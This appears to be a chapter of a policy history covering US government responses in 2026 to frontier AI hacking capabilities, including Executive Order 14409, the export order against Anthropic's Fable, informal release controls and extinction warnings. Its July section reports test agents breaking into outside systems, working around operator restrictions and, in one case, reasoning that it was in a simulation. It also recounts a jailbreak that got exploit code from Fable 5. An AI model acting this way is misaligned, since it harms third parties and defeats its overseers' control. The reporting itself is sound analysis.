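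In April the government had to decide how far to believe a company that it was describing to judges as untrustworthy. Officials disagreed about this in private. One told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics" to find "friendly ears in the government," and that it was succeeding (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The suspicion was fair, because Anthropic badly needed allies in Washington, but its motive did not affect whether OpenBSD had a bug. The same official accepted that the government had to evaluate every leading model.

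### Banks first, the cyber agency later

The Treasury was the first to act publicly. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Many were already in Washington for another event. Some people familiar with the discussions thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the feud over Anthropic.

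Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He added, in remarks quoted by Bloomberg, that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out." Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with officials. Both accounts may be true, but in Hassett's the government was already deciding when a company could release a model.

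Anthropic had also briefed NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. CISA would normally have led the response. But Axios reported in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that the administration had spent a year cutting the agency's staff and budget, and that its nominee to run the agency had been waiting even longer for Senate confirmation. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the response from the White House instead. Several people whom Axios contacted would not discuss Mythos because of the lawsuit.

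Access to the model followed no obvious plan. The NSA, the Pentagon agency that breaks into foreign networks, was already using Mythos by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps water utilities protect their networks, did not have it. By July, CISA was scanning government code with Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Congress heard about the danger later than the banks did. On 28 April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) disclosed one of the first congressional briefings, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House Homeland Security Committee staff.

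By early May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve the government's needs, which the company denied. The same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's testing center, CAISI, early access to their models.

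### The draft, the telephone calls and the second draft

Bessent, Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, saw an emergency. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, contrasts them with David Sacks and his allies in venture capital. Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a council of science advisers. He didn't deny that the models could hack, but he expected Chinese and other models to have advanced cyber abilities within six months, and concluded that the government should strengthen American systems rather than constrain American companies. Semafor reported that members of the vice president's staff and officials at the National Economic Council were also receptive to the case against the order. Hassett, the council's director, had compared the planned reviews to the Food and Drug Administration's approval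 of medicines, but Wiles played down the comparison inside the administration.

Both camps could accept most of the draft, because most of it dealt with protecting government systems. They disagreed about a clause that let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with anyone else outside the company. Technology companies wanted 14 days. In the other camp, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right urged the president to make testing mandatory.

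The White House invited company leaders on Wednesday 20 May to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

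Several outlets reported that Sacks objected directly to the president, though they disagreed on whether he did so on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. Officials had thought he supported the order. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he argued that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory, that it would slow American companies and help China, and that the companies were already cooperating.

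It is less certain whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped to stop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from them and Sacks had persuaded him not to sign. Musk called this false and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order. He and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both said the conversations took place after the president had decided. Both sides' accounts are open to doubt, because the reports rely on anonymous sources in an administration full of feuds, and Musk and Zuckerberg had good reason to avoid blame.

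The calls may not have been decisive. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation," and Politico reported that some of the most prominent chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House that it could not put off a framework forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. Sacks joined a meeting by telephone on Monday 1 June. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

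Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The signed text reduced the government's access from 90 days to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted that it also added the commerce secretary to the officials the framework's drafters had to consult. The clause ruling out licensing was already in the May draft word for word, so it did not result from Sacks's objection.

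The cut from 90 days to 30 reduced the number of models the government might have to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies once released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and the government had used the full time on each, it would have been reviewing about six models at any one time under the 90-day limit, and about two under the 30-day limit. A small testing staff would probably do two reviews better than six.

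### What is in the order

Executive Order 14409 begins with a policy section about promoting innovation and security together. Sections 2 and 3 set the work and the deadlines.

| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Committee on National Security Systems; secretary of war | Put the cyber defense of national security and military systems first |
| 2 July | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives on civilian federal systems; help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get AI security tools |
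| 2 July | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers |

Some of these tasks are firmer than others. CISA's directives bind civilian agencies, but almost any step would satisfy an instruction to take "appropriate and expeditious action". The order provides no new money, and the hiring was to go through the US Tech Force, which, according to Defense One, had hired only ten people by late May.

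The clearinghouse deals with a problem that Mythos had made urgent. If dozens of companies scan the same open-source program with similar models, its few volunteer maintainers receive the same report dozens of times, mixed with false ones. Under the order, Treasury's clearinghouse coordinates who scans what, confirms that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Companies participate voluntarily. One industry source asked Axios why Treasury should run the clearinghouse, since CISA and NIST usually do this work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspected that Treasury was chosen because of Bessent's influence over AI policy since Mythos.

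Section 3 is the part that Sacks opposed. A developer that suspects its new model is unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Federal Register text contains no deadline for the decision. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and then the developer and the government choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

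The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners," which is earlier than public release. Most reporters, including Bond and Shivaram (2026) in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, described them as a period before public release. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the April announcement. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had granted the full 30 days, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation could have started patching up to a month later. That delay would do defenders little harm if officials used the month to find and report flaws, but quite a lot if they did not. Foreign government testers might also have to wait, a concern that one of Axios' sources had raised about the May draft.

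Section 3 ends with the provision that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but this is narrower than a ban on licensing because Section 5 preserves all the powers they hold under other laws. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's next models.

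Section 4 tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Breaking into computers was already a crime, and the section creates no new offense. Görgen thought it striking that users faced criminal liability while the companies that build the models could choose whether to comply, but this overstates the change. Section 5 denies anyone the right to sue the government for failing to follow the order.

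On 5 June the White House issued a national security memorandum whose stated policy was to "accelerate the development and use of AI" in defense and intelligence. The order on AI and cybersecurity addressed the dangers of one AI ability and was not part of a plan to slow AI adoption.

### Secrecy and the voluntary framework

Classifying a benchmark can be sensible. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean little. The results may also describe unpatched flaws. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to see advanced models early.

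These reasons justify hiding the questions and some of the results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the threshold at which a model becomes "covered" or the way officials choose trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the order overall but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent." Interviewed for *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), he said he feared that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies like Anthropic. The August ruling supports this fear, because the court found that this administration had already punished Anthropic for its opinions. If the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models from different companies alike.

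Görgen, who has advised Brazil's government, also objected to the choice of agency. The FDA is a civilian regulator. The public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA works in secret, and its duty is to protect the United States, not users in other countries. Because it also spies on foreign computers, a flaw its testers find may be more valuable to it unpatched. The clearinghouse partly guards against this, provided the NSA passes on what it finds.

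The voluntary framework drew opposing objections. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said the order kicked "the can down the road" because it compelled no company to share anything. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." Critics of regulation doubted that the framework would stay voluntary. A company that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid the treatment Anthropic got, may not feel free to decline. The White House tried to reassure these critics on signing day, saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

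Before the order was signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a company that takes part ships its model later than one that doesn't, and that letting officials help choose partners lets them pick winners. They still favored the order, because without it the government would get access anyway, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. One example is the White House's resistance to Anthropic's wider release in May. They also thought that a government with no procedure would overreact after the first major AI cyberattack.

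That argument is stronger than the objections, but only for companies that want to cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. A voluntary framework does nothing about a developer that refuses to take part, and very little about a foreign developer that releases a model for anyone to download, which was close to the danger Sacks had described.

### Why a warning about hacking got through

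Platformer attributed the administration's change of mind to Mythos, and the timing supports this. But companies had warned Washington before, and Anthropic's public precautions against biological misuse in May 2025 had led to no comparable order. The cyber warning had several advantages over a biological one.

The most important factor was probably that officials could check the evidence themselves. The NSA could run the model and did not have to take Anthropic's word. A biological finding, by contrast, is an estimate of what a model might help someone do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed strong hacking skills too, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as one company's marketing.

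Protecting large banks from cyberattacks is also the concern of a powerful official, the treasury secretary, who has regular access to the president and helped to revive the order after Trump had dropped it. No official of similar rank was responsible for addressing the risk of engineered viruses or of models escaping their developers.

Officials could respond to the warning without restricting the model itself, so they also had to do little that the administration disliked. As Kingdon's theory would predict, the White House mostly adopted measures that were already available, including a version of the warning-sharing center in its 2025 Action Plan. The one new idea that might have delayed a release was voluntary, but it still nearly prevented the order.

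Unusually, officials wanted the capability they were being warned about. "Every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic's models, one administration official told Axios in April, explaining that the Energy Department was worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid. A model that could attack the grid could also find its weak points before an attacker did. Anthropic had made the warning easy to accept by presenting Mythos as a reason for America to keep its lead in AI, and it had not asked for a law. A developer that reports a model's skill at designing biological viruses, or its tendency to deceive its testers, has much less to offer the agencies it is trying to persuade.

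## June to August 2026: escaped test agents and informal control over releases

The June order let developers decide whether the government could test their models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used an export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added filters that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around those filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

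On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). Five other companies reportedly helped trigger the government crackdown, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, which also said that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily.

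On Friday Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's direction, called Dario Amodei to say that a letter was coming. The letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

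Anthropic and the administration disagree about most of what happened before the letter. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue." A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Relations were already bad. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos.

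On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter two days after the order. However, a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. Nobody has published the government's tests. Officials may also have worried more about the next jailbreak than this one, since the filters were the main difference between Fable and Mythos.

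### An export law for a chatbot

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but his order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada.

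The legal difficulty is that a person who uses a model over the internet may not be receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument. Under the export rules, a company that "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

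Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If that works, access to the model gradually gives away the technology. But people can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules expressly do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain." Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, was somewhat more favorable. He saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework," which he thought the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had lacked.

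The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick to justify the order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic complied and sent engineers to Washington.

Lutnick lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

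Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick wrote that he could bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep these commitments, techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Lutnick set no time limit on restoring them.

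### "No such permission is required or granted"

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer," according to Quartz (2026).

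CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model widely. OpenAI did so two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right as a matter of law, because the June order created no licensing requirement and nobody had sent OpenAI a letter like Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic, its main rival, lose its best product within hours of reportedly refusing an informal request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the action against Anthropic was already having its intended effect on other developers. That pressure probably explains most of OpenAI's cooperation, though the company had been showing the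 model to officials since before the Fable order and also wanted a say in the testing framework that the June order had promised. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default."

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave selected defenders early access to their strongest hacking models, through programs called Glasswing and Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists, through a new clearinghouse program named Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The June order lets officials help choose trusted partners, but under a framework that did not yet exist in July.

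### The agents that got out

None of these controls applied to the companies' own test environments. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. The dates in the table come from the companies' accounts: OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

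| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, accounts on four other services, and OpenAI's own network | Three organizations, which Anthropic did not name |
| When agents first entered outside systems | 9 July | April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the company knew | 19 and 20 July | 23 and 24 July |
| When it told those affected | Hugging Face by 21 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three |
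| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

During a very hard hacking test, with many of their usual safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents searched other people's computers for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to sell did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version that had just gone on sale, also took part.

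OpenAI disclosed what had happened within about a day of understanding it. But one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure. When the security team opened an incident over related problems on 5 July, the people leading the response did not understand the significance of those signs, and the hacking tests soon resumed.

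Anthropic's incidents did less damage but went unnoticed for longer. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. In the most serious case, the model Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and kept going after recognizing that the company was real. The newest of the three models involved stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its target.

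Anthropic called the episode closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because it had told the models they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. This is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Mythos 5, which reasoned that its planned attack would be wrong on the real internet and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic conceded that this model's behavior fell short.

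OpenAI's case more clearly fits the usual definition of loss of control. For days, its agents worked around restrictions their operators had deliberately imposed, without the operators knowing. Staff could still shut the tests down once they noticed. Meta also disclosed a break-in during testing, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions during a test by Britain's AISI.

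Neither OpenAI's July announcement nor Anthropic's gives a date for when the company told the US government. No federal law required either company to notify the government. Anthropic had promised on 30 June to notify officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but that promise seems to be about outside attackers and does not obviously cover a break-in by its own model.

### The framework nobody could read

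On Tuesday 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to review the testing framework, which had been due three days earlier under the June order. The companies agreed to it. The White House then declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. A small developer outside the meeting could not tell whether its next model would need a month of government review, which made it hard to promise customers a launch date. The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News.

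CAISI's place in the framework was also unclear. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the June order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role. In practice, CAISI had been central all summer, testing GPT-5.6 and both versions of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both versions "extraordinarily strong." This appears to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes, although safeguards can be strong in general and still leave one known gap open.

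*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. The description is accurate, because in under eight weeks the government had used an export order, a private request, an approval process for partner lists and an unpublished agreement. A company could have learned little about the next measure from studying an earlier one.

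### Is informal control a good idea?

The main advantage of informal control is speed. Jassy called Bessent on a Thursday, and by Friday night nobody could use Fable. A licensing agency would have taken longer to act, and neither California's law nor New York's lets officials withdraw a model. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, a day's delay could have mattered a great deal.

Some secrecy is also necessary, because officials and developers have to be able to discuss a working jailbreak without revealing it to attackers. Informal arrangements are also flexible. The government held GPT-5.6 to a limited release for 13 days, whereas a threshold in a statute might stay in place for years after it stopped making sense.

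The drawback of informal control is that nobody knows what the standard is. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that is impossible to jailbreak. Officials presumably required more than that for a recall, but they never published their standard. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these. With a published scale of this kind, the two sides could have argued in June about the jailbreak's severity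 instead of each other's attitude.

Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable but stayed on sale. The government issued an order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but the Brennan Center noted that a federal judge had already found this administration's blacklisting of Anthropic unconstitutional. The center also worried that developers could appeal directly to an openly transactional president, and noted that some had donated to him.

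Appeals are the hardest problem, because a company that receives only a telephone call has nothing to challenge, especially if the White House says that it never granted or withheld permission. A company that receives an export order can at least go to court, though the process is slow and its product is off the market in the meantime.

The argument that the government must be able to act quickly supports an emergency power. It is a much weaker reason for keeping the rules secret in August, when there was no such emergency and officials had spent two months writing them. Anthropic had strong reason to resent the intervention, but it still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to write the process into law and make it "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

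### Did real incidents count for more than forecasts?

Birkland's work on disasters suggests that the Hugging Face attack should have prompted legislators to respond. The attack had a named victim, an admitted culprit and a date, while the extinction statement of 2023 offered none of these. Congressmen did begin to cite the attack, and bills followed.

The White House's toughest action of the summer, the Fable order, came more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure. It followed a demonstration in which Fable found some minor flaws at researchers' request and nobody was hurt. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) connected the August meeting with the break-ins, but Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June with a deadline of 1 August, so it would probably have arrived at about the same time without them. Nobody reported an export order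 against OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's servers.

Politics may explain some of this, since OpenAI had been the more accommodating company. The government's methods also applied only to models on their way to customers. CAISI had examined GPT-5.6 days before the model's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it was reviewing a product about to go on sale, and the break-in came from a test inside OpenAI with safeguards turned down. The research model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so there was no launch to delay. The White House, at least, gave more weight to a danger that officials could reproduce and stop by blocking a release than to a real break-in that they could not have stopped that way.

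Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, responded most quickly. It began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and suspended its own hacking tests the same day, without an official asking it to.

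## September to December 2026: extinction warnings, a presidential denial and a voluntary accord

By September Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models getting into other organizations' systems, and OpenAI's agents had appeared on US government websites. That month several people at the leading companies warned that AI might escape human control or even wipe out humanity, and President Trump called this a hoax. Two weeks later he signed a safety agreement with leaders of the same companies.

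### A resignation, an estimate and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in a post on X. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Coxon wanted a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Coxon also warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

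The newsletter also carried a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic and leads its work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year. Nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases, so it is mostly a sign to officials of how worried a well-informed person is. Because Hubinger was worried about later models, tests of current ones could not show whether he was right.

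On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that by Monday Sam Altman and Elon Musk had echoed him and stocks had fallen. In essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations, Amodei and Altman argued that governments should regulate the most capable models and require independent tests before release. OpenAI also argued that the companies needed independent auditors even if the government would not regulate.

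In 2023 Altman had proposed licenses for systems he thought might be a long way off. The testing rule he asked for in autumn 2026 would have applied to the next model OpenAI launched, and could have cost the company money within months.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump started responding on Sunday. During a trip to Ireland, he described the people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) quotes him calling the predictions of extinction "things that won't happen."

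On Monday he published six posts on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that the fear that AI would destroy humanity was a hoax, like global warming and the investigation into his links with Russia. He said the people behind it belonged to a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and called them "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers." He claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel," and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy."

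The same day, he telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

Trump's more serious argument was that the United States was winning the AI race with China, by about a year according to Mills, and must not lose it. He said any slowdown would squander the lead because China would not slow down too. In his telling, the warnings helped China, whatever the people who issued them intended. He claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" a policy of leaving AI unhindered but, as Stan noted, did not say where Xi had done so. He also called AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History,"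 and complained that Google planned to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

Trump made two claims, that the danger does not exist and that the United States would lose too much by being cautious while China is racing. Someone who takes extinction seriously could accept the second claim, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Its strength also depends on the size of the lead over China. If the lead is a year, six weeks of extra testing would take up about a ninth of it. Chinese officials were more worried than Trump suggested. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security published an article describing AI as a danger to national security, though the minister was largely concerned with what foreign powers might do with it.

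### What the companies stood to gain

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, is one answer to Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation. In 2009 it supported the law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its smaller rivals complained that the new limits on advertising would lock in its lead. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry or its biggest firms bend regulation to their own benefit.

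David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, writing on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging startups. His concern was that safety rules can burden startups more than large companies. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for a startup with $100 million. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting small developers from such rules. California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts small developers from most of its duties.

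Sacks, who had already portrayed the alarm as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, went further in September 2026. According to Basu, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI. They had no verifiable proof of coordination, but the point about open-source AI deserves an answer. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back, so an open-source developer might be unable to obey a rule that lets officials recall a dangerous model. The same rule would only be a nuisance for Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their models on servers they control. Exempting small companies would not solve this, because some of the open-source rivals are large.

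Others thought the motive was money, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fresh capital first. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. A warning can serve both purposes if it makes the product sound powerful and the company careful. But it is risky marketing because investors may take the warning literally, and stocks did fall that week.

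Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected to what the warnings left out. She said the industry was more comfortable turning the conversation toward unproven threats than talking about the environmental effects of data centers, uncontrolled hacking by AI agents, mass surveillance or AI in warfare. She pointed out that military systems using AI "are already used to kill people." Critics had made a similar complaint in 2023, but it was stronger in 2026 because the Pentagon had by then fought Anthropic in court over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't answer the complaint, because they tested the public, not officials.

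An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves," and noted that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

Anthropic's defense is fair but limited. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023, long before the company had a listing to promote, and it has since funded political campaigns for safeguards. OpenAI's record is much less consistent. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing had faded by 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund opposed to strict AI rules. The pause in training is better evidence, because idle computers are expensive. But outsiders cannot judge what OpenAI gave up without knowing how long the pause lasted and which models it affected.

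Trump and Sacks also can't both be right about the companies' motives. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, as Trump says, asking for them is a major sacrifice and the warning deserves a serious hearing. Sacks's claim that the rules would entrench the companies is more plausible, and self-interest could then explain the request, but his claim also depends on what a particular bill contains.

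### How much should a warning change an official's mind?

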